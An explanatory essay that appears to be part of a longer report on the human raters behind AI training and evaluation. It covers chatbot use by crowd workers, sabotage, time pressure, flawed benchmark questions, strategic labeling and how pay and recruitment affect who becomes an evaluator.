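| Saving effort | Clicks at random, follows a shortcut or uses a chatbot | Very short times, contradictory answers to repeated items, or the same phrases from different raters |
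| Passing review | Records whatever the reviewer or the other raters will accept | High agreement and few unusual answers |
| Steering the model | Exaggerates a preference | Consistent votes that look like a strong, sincere taste |
| Protest | Chooses the worse answer on purpose | Scores below chance on golden questions |

None of these traces is proof. An expert may work fast because of skill, and raters may agree because the answers are clear. A rater can also have several motives at once. For example, one who resents the job may rush through it and take care only with items that look like checks.

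### Handing the work to a chatbot

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract to about 100 words. They trained a classifier on older summaries by people and new ones by ChatGPT, then ran it on the workers' summaries. It labelled 33% to 46% of them as written by a chatbot, depending on the confidence threshold. Only 44 workers took part, so the true share could have been as low as 20% or as high as 60%. The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which showed that five workers' summaries contained no pasted text. The classifier labelled all five as written by people.

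In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of summarizing task to workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third used a chatbot. They then tested ways to prevent this with 720 new workers. Without any precautions, an estimated 27.6% used one. The estimate fell to about 16% when they told workers directly not to use a chatbot and also either blocked copying and pasting or showed the abstract as an image. Asking more gently for a summary "in your own words" made no clear difference.

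The ban on chatbots also led workers to keep fewer of the abstract's key terms, even in summaries that the classifier labelled as human. The chatbot summaries kept more key terms than the human ones but were much more alike. A company that wants good summaries might not mind the similarity, but one paying to learn how people's opinions differ would not get that information.

Those estimates are now history. Chatbots can read images, so showing the text as a picture is no longer much of an obstacle. More recently, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen chatbot use. This is the share of researchers who noticed it at all, so it can't be compared with the 2023 estimates of how many workers did it. Researchers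 who worried about chatbots were also more likely to respond. (Nine respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

The most common clues that workers had used chatbots were a chatbot-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Fourteen had noticed very similar answers from different workers, and nine had heard about the chatbot use from the workers. Most of the 44 had expected the problem and taken precautions, such as warnings and attention checks, but had still seen it happen.

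Chatbot use is harder to detect in preference comparisons than in written answers. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits only "A" or "B", which looks the same as a choice the rater made alone. A company can ask raters to explain their choices in writing, but a chatbot can write the explanations too.

A related dispute is about surveys filled in by chatbots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in 2025 that chatbots could infiltrate online surveys. Prolific, which makes its money from human participants, then funded a study of how often this happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk.

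Prolific has a commercial interest in a low figure, built the detector and employs two of the study's authors. Westwood, who declined to collaborate on the study, objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the detector. In Prolific's own test, the detector caught all 125 AI-completed surveys and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the test used only five AI systems, and an agent designed to avoid detection might evade it.

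Westwood and Prolific disagree less than it seems, because Westwood showed that participation can be automated and Prolific estimated how often it is. Even if few participants are automated, many human participants may still ask a chatbot for help. Andrew Gordon, the lead author of Prolific's study, also worked on the 2023 study that found about a third of Prolific workers used chatbots to write summaries.

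Several contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for using AI to do their work, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. Another 404 Media article, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), reports that OpenAI has contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. They read a user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique several possible replies.

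One contractor told Cox that people who use AI to do the work are "let go for it all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using chatbots to complete projects, and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

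To catch contractors who use chatbots, reviewers look for repeated words, certain punctuation habits and very fast work. An internal document tells them not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to tell contractors what made them suspicious. This secrecy makes the clues harder to avoid, but it also makes it harder for an honest contractor who writes like a chatbot to contest a decision.

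These anonymous accounts cannot show how common chatbot use is. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which, according to one internal document, can involve more than ten thousand people. Counting the contractors removed for it would also be unreliable, because reviewers will miss some who use chatbots and may wrongly accuse others.

Chatbot use also weakens the usual checks on raters. A good chatbot will usually get golden questions right, and raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, which peer prediction rewards. A rater could collect accuracy bonuses without reading anything. The company would then be paying for a chatbot's opinions instead of a human's, possibly from the model it wanted to evaluate.

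### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had helped train models for various AI companies and wanted to sabotage them. The contractor said they either chose at random, without concentrating, or deliberately picked the worst answer. Cox doesn't name the companies, so the account can't be tied to OpenAI or Mercor, and Mercor's reply was only about chatbot use. A single anonymous account also isn't enough to tell how common sabotage is.

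Deliberately voting for the worse answer distorts the result twice as much as clicking at random. Suppose again that 80% of careful raters prefer A to B. If 10% of the raters click at random, A's share of the votes falls to 77%. If that 10% instead vote for the answer they think is worse, it falls to 74%, the same as if 20% had clicked at random.

Deliberate sabotage is also easier to catch than guessing. When golden questions have two options, a rater who guesses will get about half of them right, while one who always picks the worse answer will get almost none. The main innocent explanation for such a low score is misreading the scale. A saboteur who sometimes clicks at random would be harder to spot, and one who recognises the golden questions could answer them correctly and sabotage the rest.

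The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. If 300 people vote on the same pair, one saboteur lowers A's share by only 0.2 percentage points. But if a company collects one vote per pair, every false vote produces a false label.

### Deadlines, changing rules and lost work

Some raters cut corners because they don't have time to do the job properly. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal of the Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Google's AI products, for an article. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist quoted in the article, reposted it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (2025).

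One rater said her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, although she still had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each. If a task has two such answers, reading them at 250 words a minute takes about four minutes, so the new limit would cut the time left for fact-checking and rating from 26 minutes to 11. A rater who stops looking up sources under these conditions may be trying to meet the time limit rather than cheating.

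Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, but within months a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Others said the guidelines changed too quickly for them to apply consistently. Google stopped letting contractors skip prompts on subjects they didn't know, and told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One rater said he got several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to judge.

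The interviews also show how pressure to pass review can distort ratings. When two raters disagreed, they had to meet and settle on an answer. One rater said the more domineering of the two "bullied the other" into changing their answer. Such meetings can correct mistakes, but they can also raise agreement without improving accuracy. A company could guard against this by keeping each rater's original answer and checking whether the changes improved accuracy on items with known answers.

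GlobalLogic's raters also had reason to fear for their jobs. Several workers told Bansal that rolling layoffs since the start of 2025 had cut the workforce to about 1,500, when the more skilled raters alone had once numbered nearly 2,000. Google said that its suppliers employ the raters. It also said that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

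*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes similar conditions across the American industry. The Communications Workers of America, a union, wrote it with the campaign group TechEquity to argue for better treatment of data workers. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers, and people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had not had enough training. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work as problems.

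Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Eight unpaid hours of waiting would lower their effective wage to $11.76 an hour. When workers are paid per task, an unreliable supply of work also gives them a reason to rush through as many tasks as possible while they last.

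### When an AI checks the work

People may also behave differently when an AI system grades them. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested this in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. They had 208 people on Prolific each write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes, for $8 plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a human grader or to ChatGPT, and told them which. Later, both ChatGPT and three graduate students graded all the captions.

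| | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from the students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often. Pasting suggests outside help, though not always from a chatbot. The difference in pasting is less certain than it looks, because a few people did most of it. Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds. If one group had about ten more of them than the other, that would explain the whole gap.

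The effect on quality is unclear. ChatGPT gave lower grades to people who had expected ChatGPT to grade them, while the students gave them slightly higher grades. Almog and colleagues conclude that quality fell, because both ChatGPT and the students gave these people lower grades than others whose captions were the same length. But expecting ChatGPT led people to write more, and longer captions tended to get better grades, so comparing only captions of equal length leaves out one of the benefits.

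The experiment also tested a way to get people to admit using AI. When the researchers asked directly, 13 people said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. The researchers then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 people said it would.

Companies still have a strong reason to use AI graders, because ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67, while the students cost $6,480. The captions task involved writing, so the results may not apply to raters who only click. They are more relevant to raters who write critiques, especially if only a machine will read those critiques.

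### Prizes for questions that defeat AI

Rewarding something that only resembles quality can damage the data even when everyone is honest. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper.

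A question qualified for *Humanity's Last Exam* only if leading AI models answered it incorrectly. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 met this requirement and went to human reviewers. The organisers took the models' failure as a sign that a question was hard, but a model that answers correctly is also marked wrong when the official answer is wrong.

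Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter lets through 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Better models would raise that share further, to 34% if they could solve 90% of the sound questions.

The prizes could make this worse, because they give authors a reason to keep changing a question until the models fail. Some changes will make the question ambiguous or its answer wrong, though the author may still believe the answer is right. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but they didn't have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, and questions this hard must often have needed longer.

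Later audits found many errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers to the public questions, and with about 18% in a check that focused on biology, chemistry and health. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions, in which 16 official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question on metal fatigue depended on which of two equally standard values was used for the maximum number of cycles.

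These figures aren't directly comparable, because an expert who disagrees with an answer may be wrong, and the physics review covered only questions that required several steps of reasoning. Still, an error rate near 15% matters a lot when developers compare models that differ by a few points.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) checks and revises the test, and puts questions whose answers are still disputed in a separate set. The original organisers also set up HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

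*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) shows how to catch more mistakes before a test is released. Its questions had to be hard enough for AI that no more than three of five models could answer them correctly. Contributors had to write out a full solution to each question, and in several cases they discovered in doing so that their own answer was wrong. They later reviewed one another's questions and solutions. Every question that no model had solved was also rechecked, since those are the most likely to have a wrong official answer. Companies could similarly pay red-teamers only for failures that come with a written explanation.

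### Pulling a model towards one's own view

Some raters care how the model turns out. Someone who wants chatbots to be brief can vote for brief answers, and if that is their honest opinion, the developer wants to know it. Their voting becomes strategic labeling when they exaggerate that opinion to get more influence.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two raters and two options. Suppose the options are chatbot styles. The balanced style has 0.5 points each for brevity and warmth, while the terse style has 0.75 points for brevity and none for warmth. One rater values only brevity, the other values only warmth, and the developer picks the style with the higher total score.

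| | Balanced style | Terse style |
|---|---|---|
| Honest score from the rater who values brevity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Honest score from the rater who values warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Score if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the exaggeration | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer picks the balanced style. But the first rater can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. This lowers their reported score for the balanced style to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the developer picks the terse style instead. The first rater gains 0.25 points and the second loses 0.5.

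Raters usually vote instead of giving scores, but they can exaggerate in the same way when they vote. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the first rater would choose the terse style 56% of the time when honest and 68% when exaggerating. The second rater chooses it 38% of the time, so the exaggeration raises the terse style's share of their combined votes from 47% to 53%. Someone looking only at the votes could not detect the exaggeration, because some people sincerely dislike warm chatbots.

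In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost worthless to everyone else. Suppose a developer is choosing between two options, and most raters mildly prefer accurate answers. One option is very accurate. The other is inaccurate, but has a tiny amount of something one rater likes and a lot of exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. That rater can pretend to love exclamation marks and outweigh the others' mild preferences, because the developer trusts what raters say about how strong their preferences are.

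A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the total satisfaction that the best model would provide.

The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. If at least three options can win, the only voting rule that nobody can manipulate is one that always picks the same voter's favorite. Suppose that voter is one of ten raters. That rater gets 1 point from option A and 0.99 from option B, while the other nine get nothing from A and 1 point each from B. The rule picks A, which gives the group 1 point in total, although B would give 9.99. Choosing the decisive voter by lottery doesn't remove the problem.

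This is a limit on what any method can guarantee in the worst case, so the loss may be much smaller in practice. If the raters mostly agree, following one of them loses little. The researchers also show that, under extra assumptions, a different method loses less. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, such as warmth, and uses the median. If five raters value warmth at −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, both the mean and the median are 1. If the last rater claims 30 instead of 3, the mean jumps to 6.4 but the median stays at 1.

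The median method isn't perfectly strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate each rater's values from a limited number of comparisons. The most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The method therefore needs many varied comparisons from each rater. If each rater supplies enough, it also gets closer to the best possible model as the number of raters grows.

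Its most doubtful assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently. In the example of the two styles, the chatbot could gain brevity only by losing warmth, so the guarantee wouldn't apply. Real features often conflict like this. A more thorough answer, for example, has to be longer. The results are also purely mathematical, and the researchers didn't test whether human raters exaggerate or whether using the median discourages them from doing so.

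Most paid raters probably have little chance to steer a model deliberately. One Google rater told Bansal they had no idea how their work was being used "or to what end". Explaining the purpose might make raters more careful, as it seems to have done for the workers who counted malaria parasites. But anyone who wanted to steer the model would then also know which votes to exaggerate.

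## How does the offer change who becomes an evaluator?

Telling people what their ratings are for may attract some and put others off before any rating begins. Money has the same effect. A $5,000 prize appeals to people who think they can win it, while a call for volunteers appeals to people who have free time and care about the result.

The best experiments on this selection effect recruited health workers and civil servants rather than people who judge AI. The closest parallel to expert judgment of AI is peer review of scientific papers. Experts usually do this work unpaid, but several journals have tried paying them.

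### Separating who comes from how they work

Suppose volunteers catch 80% of the errors planted in a set of chatbot answers, and paid raters catch 70%. As with the planet hunters, comparing the two groups can't show whether payment made people less careful or the volunteers were more careful to begin with.

Splitting the gap takes a third group, made up of people who answered the call for volunteers and then got paid after all. If they catch 78% of the errors, payment accounts for 2 points of the gap and sorting for the other 8:

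80 − 70 = (80 − 78) + (78 − 70)

Another method is to advertise different offers and then treat all the recruits alike. The weakness of both methods is that people may react to the change itself. For example, the cookie tasters who unexpectedly lost their pay seem to have become sloppier.

Who an offer attracts can matter as much as how much it motivates them. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2000 study by the economist Edward Lazear as the only one to measure the two effects separately inside a firm. Each was about 22%.

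### Three recruitment drives

In 2011 the Mexican government hired 350 people to help improve public services in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive as an experiment. The adverts offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. Every applicant took a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

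The higher wage attracted abler people. Their IQ scores were 0.19 standard deviations higher on average, or about 3 points, and they had earned 22% more in their previous jobs, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, from J-PAL, a research centre for field experiments. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service. That small difference may not be real, because applicants have a reason to sound public-spirited in an exam for a government job, especially a well-paid one. But there was no sign that the higher wage put off people who cared about the work. It also raised the share of job offers accepted from 43% to 58%. The study did not look at how well the recruits did the job.

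*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found a less welcome effect in Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting women to visit homes, check on mothers before and after birth, and sell health products for a small profit. The work was part-time, and earnings varied widely. BRAC showed each group of women one of three leaflets, which gave monthly earnings as at least 7,000 shillings (about $2), up to 30,000 ($9) or up to 200,000 ($59).

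J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that about three women applied for each post when the leaflet gave the highest earnings figure, compared with two when it gave the lowest. But the highest figure made women who had already volunteered in health care less likely to apply. A separate experiment with 6,845 women suggests why. About 47% of those who saw the highest figure thought the job put making money ahead of helping the community, compared with 40% of the comparison group.

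The women who joined after seeing the lowest earnings figure did more of the checks on mothers and got better performance scores. Within two years, a fifth of them had left, compared with about a third of the women recruited with the highest figure. BRAC now plays down the earnings when it recruits and describes the role more as volunteering.

It is uncertain how much of this came from sorting. In an earlier survey, the most anyone in the job earned in a month was 200,000 shillings, so many of the women who applied after seeing that figure must have been disappointed. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the extra departures to a bad surprise about pay. Disappointed workers may also do fewer checks, whatever their reasons for applying.

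Ashraf and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation in an experiment in Zambia. In 2010 the government created the post of community health assistant for work that charities and volunteers had done informally. Recruitment posters in half of 48 districts used the phrase "boost your career" and mentioned the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer. Posters in the other districts used the line "Want to serve your community?" None stated a wage.

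All the recruits then trained together for a year and got the same information about promotion. To check that this had worked, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on promotion than the others. After the training, the two groups divided their beans in much the same way.

The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results and more ambition. On average, these applicants seemed less committed to their communities, although the difference could be due to chance. But local hiring panels strongly favoured applicants with top exam results, and the best-qualified applicants were equally committed in both sets of districts. As a result, recruits in the districts with career posters were better qualified and no less committed.

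Over 18 months, those recruits made 29% more home visits than the others and held twice as many community meetings, although they reported similar hours. About 16% of young children in their areas were underweight, compared with 21% elsewhere, a difference that was borderline statistically significant.

The recruits in the other districts were also surprised, because they learned about the promotions only after joining. If they disliked the news, some of the gap may come from lost motivation. Ashraf and colleagues think this unlikely, because the gap didn't change from one half-year to the next and both groups were equally likely to stay, but they don't rule it out.

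| | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adverts varied | A wage of about $500 or $375 a month | Possible earnings of about $2, $9 or $59 a month | Career benefits or service to the community |
| Who applied for the more lucrative offer | Abler people, at least as interested in public service | More people, but fewer past volunteers | Better-qualified people, perhaps less committed on average |
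| How those recruits performed | Not studied | Fewer checks on mothers, more departures | 29% more home visits |

### Why the results differ

How employers choose among applicants may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a rating job pays $100 an hour. A doctor who can earn $200 elsewhere will take it only if they value its purpose at $100 an hour or more, while a graduate who can earn $30 elsewhere may take it without caring about the purpose. If the pay rises to $150, doctors who value the purpose at only $50 will start to apply, which lowers the average commitment among doctors. But the job will now also attract specialists who can earn $250 elsewhere, provided they value the purpose at $100 or more.

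An employer that hires the most skilled applicants therefore gains skill after the rise without losing commitment, while one that hires at random loses some commitment. Ashraf and colleagues checked this by drawing imaginary recruits at random from the real applicants. In the career districts, these recruits were typically less committed than the people the panels chose. BRAC had only two or three applicants for each post, so it had less chance to make up for a change in who applied.

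This reasoning holds only if people know that the job helps others and the employer can recognise ability. Skilled people must also be able to earn more elsewhere, or they would all apply whether they cared or not.

The adverts also differed in how much they could change people's idea of the job. The higher Mexican wage was a third above the lower one, and both were in line with what applicants had earned before. In Uganda the highest advertised figure was nearly thirty times the lowest, which may have made charity work look like a sales job. The Zambian posters offered promotion to jobs such as nursing, which also help people.

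With one experiment in each country, we can't tell which difference mattered most. But the results conflict less than they first appear to, because the more lucrative offer attracted more able applicants in Mexico and Zambia, and seems to have attracted less committed ones, on average, in Uganda and Zambia. A company that recruits evaluators can test their skill with golden questions, but it has no good test of candour. Who applies therefore matters more when the work depends on qualities the company can't test.

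### Paying scientists to review papers

Judging a long AI answer in one's own field is very similar to reviewing a paper for a journal. Journals ask experts to read a paper closely, find its faults and report them honestly. These reviewers have no answer key and are usually unpaid.

*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of payment at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal included an offer of $250 in its invitations to reviewers in alternating two-week periods. It sent 715 invitations, 414 of them with the offer.

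| | Offered $250 | Offered nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 52.7% | 47.8% |
| Submitted a review | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| Typical time to finish | 11 days | 12 days |
| Median quality score, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance, but the difference in completed reviews is statistically significant (p = 0.04). Some of that difference arose because, among people who agreed to review, those with an offer were more likely to send in a review (94%) than those without one (88%).

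The extra reviews were expensive because the journal also paid people who would have reviewed for free. At the unpaid group's rate, the 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews instead of 206. The journal spent $51,500 on those 206, or more than $1,600 per additional review. An earlier summary of the trial, *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, puts the cost of paying every reviewer at nearly $150,000 a year.

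The editors who handled the papers scored the quality of only 205 of the 333 reviews. A single score for a whole report is also a rough measure, and may not show whether a reviewer missed a serious error. Equal scores could also result from two effects cancelling out, if the money attracted better reviewers but made them less thorough, or the reverse. The trial can't separate these effects because reviewers knew about the money before they accepted. Still, if payment had made experts much less careful, some sign of it should have appeared in the scores.

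The fee depended only on finishing the review, so it gave reviewers no extra reason to be thorough. Concern for their reputations may have improved quality more than the fee did, because the editor knows who they are. An expert who rates chatbot answers through a data company has less of a reputation to protect, so the quality of paid AI evaluations may be lower than this result suggests.

A $100 gift card cut the typical review time at the *Journal of Public Economics* by eight days, according to Cotton and colleagues. *Biology Open* paid reviewers $284 per review. Its paid reviews took 4.6 working days on average, compared with 38 days for unpaid ones, and quality did not suffer, according to Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, a summary of an article in *Nature*.

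A difference that large probably comes partly from a change in who reviews. A journal that pays for fast reviews will also attract reviewers who have time to do them quickly. Academica's *Compensating peer reviewers may speed up publishing process* notes that some academics worry regular payment would lead reviewers to favour quantity over quality. Trials that pay for a single review can't test whether regular payment has this effect.

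### The market for experts in 2026

AI developers now recruit many of their evaluators from the professions. The job site AITraining.jobs collects adverts from the companies that supply these evaluators. On December 4, 2026, it listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. *The AI Training Rate Card*, on the same site, compares the median rate at each company.

| Kind of work | Lowest company median | Highest company median |
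|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and AI safety, open to US residents | $50 (Mercor) | $150 (AfterQuery) |
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $24 (Volga Partners) | $300 (Surge AI) |
| Medicine and nursing, all countries | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law, all countries | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Software and IT, all countries | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |

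These are advertised rates, and what people earn also depends on how many hours of work there are and how many applicants get any, which can't be known from an advert for $300 an hour. Job sites like these may also earn referral fees, which would give them a reason to make the work look attractive. A single category can include both a surgeon and a billing clerk, so some of the gaps between companies come from differences in the work itself.

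Even so, the rates are far above the $15 an hour that the typical American data worker reported in the union survey, and high enough to attract people who would never consider ordinary rating work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work.

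*Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, an article from the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism, describes four journalists who took AI work when they were short of work or money. Darius Osborne said he took a job labelling AI videos for Meta because he couldn't find a staff job at a newspaper. Khaleda Khan searched for media work for four or five months before joining xAI. Both earned more than they had in journalism. Bisma Farooq, a freelancer in India, took annotation work paid by the task to cover her bills, but found it exhausting and stopped. Bettina Blass, a German freelancer whose assignments were drying up, helped a start-up build an editing tool. Farooq and Blass said that journalism usually paid better.

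Four people can't represent a whole industry, but their accounts suggest a problem with applying the Zambian result to AI. In Zambia, the most skilled applicants had to care about the job because they were giving up something better. An expert who has just lost a job gives up much less, and may apply without caring whether the model turns out well. A developer can still get excellent judgments from such people if it can check their work, but it can't assume that highly qualified applicants apply because they believe in the project.

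The same reasoning suggests that evaluators' motives could change with the job market, even if the pay stays the same. When law firms are hiring, a lawyer who rates legal answers for $100 an hour may well be doing it out of interest. If the firms stop hiring, many more lawyers will apply, most of them because they need the money. Applicants could then do better on the developer's exam but be less interested in the work.

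### When people choose their own tasks

People also self-select after they join, by choosing which tasks to do. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that this had undermined one of its own experiments, which measured programmers' speed rather than their judgment.

In early 2025 METR paid experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second study in August 2025, when better AI tools were available, and paid $50 an hour. Ten programmers from the first study and 47 new ones took part.

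This time the tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR considers the results unreliable. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

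Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, or 31% overall. If the programmer keeps those three out of the experiment, even a perfectly run experiment will measure a saving of only 10%.

Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks the lower pay made people choosier but that the better tools had a larger effect. It can't separate the two effects because it cut the pay while the tools were improving. For its next studies, it is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay.

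Studies of evaluators could fail in the same way. A company that wants to know how well doctors judge medical advice without a chatbot's help may find that the doctors who rely on chatbots most won't take part. If raters can choose their own items, they may leave the hard ones to others, and their accuracy will look better than it would on a fair sample. Assigning items at random would prevent this if raters can't skip them. But forcing people to judge subjects they don't know causes other errors, as some of Google's raters complained. A company could instead let raters skip items and record each skip, so that it would at least know which items its accuracy figures leave out.

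### How researchers set and record pay

Crowd workers also take part in studies of how people make decisions with advice from AI. They may predict whether a defendant will reoffend or decide whether a post is hate speech, but nothing happens to them or anyone else if they get it wrong. Researchers often use a bonus to make them care about the answer. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such studies, published up to November 2023, to see how the researchers set the pay.

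Of the 97 papers, 83 mentioned a base payment, 52 mentioned a bonus, and eight didn't mention incentives. Most researchers gave no reason for the amounts they chose, although a few cited the minimum wage or a platform's recommended rate. Most bonuses depended on performance, usually accuracy. In one study, participants earned $1 for taking part and another $5 if they were right more than 65% of the time. In another, they gained 5 cents for each correct prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

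Only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results. The few that deliberately varied the incentives got different results. One found that rewards changed how much people over-relied on AI, and another found that the amount at stake made no difference to their trust in a model. These studies used different tasks and measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

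Only five papers discussed how the researchers explained the pay to participants. In one study, the researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the most thorough half of participants, then paid it to everyone. Nobody lost money, but crowd workers who discover such tricks may take the next promise of a bonus less seriously.

Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers first write down what the incentive is for and what behaviour they want. They should then set a fair base payment, ideally after a small pilot, and decide whether a bonus would help. Afterwards, they should ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them, and consider how it may have affected the results.

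Choosing what to reward can be harder than choosing the amount. Kaur and colleagues discuss a published study in which people planned trips with advice from AI and earned 20 pence for each correct answer. They could earn much of that money by accepting whatever the AI suggested. A bonus for answering correctly when the AI was wrong would encourage people to think for themselves. Kaur and colleagues advise against it because the researchers wanted to measure how much people rely on AI when nobody steers them, and the bonus would have changed that behaviour. A company that hires people to catch an AI's mistakes isn't trying to measure their usual behaviour, so it could use the bonus.

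For the published paper, they offer a template that researchers can fill in. It records:

- the purpose of the incentives
- the base rate per hour and the reason for it
- the largest possible bonus and the rule for earning it
- the average and median amounts that participants received

They have also set up a public collection of pay schemes from earlier studies that other researchers can add to. They illustrate their advice by applying it to two published studies without rerunning either, so there is no evidence yet that the advice leads to better judgments.

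The template would make it easier to compare studies that paid different amounts, but it has no entry for the people who turned the offer down. Even if a paper reported its pay in full, readers might still not know whether a bonus made people more careful or attracted people who were already careful. Researchers could add how many people saw the offer, how many accepted it and how many left before the end at each rate of pay.
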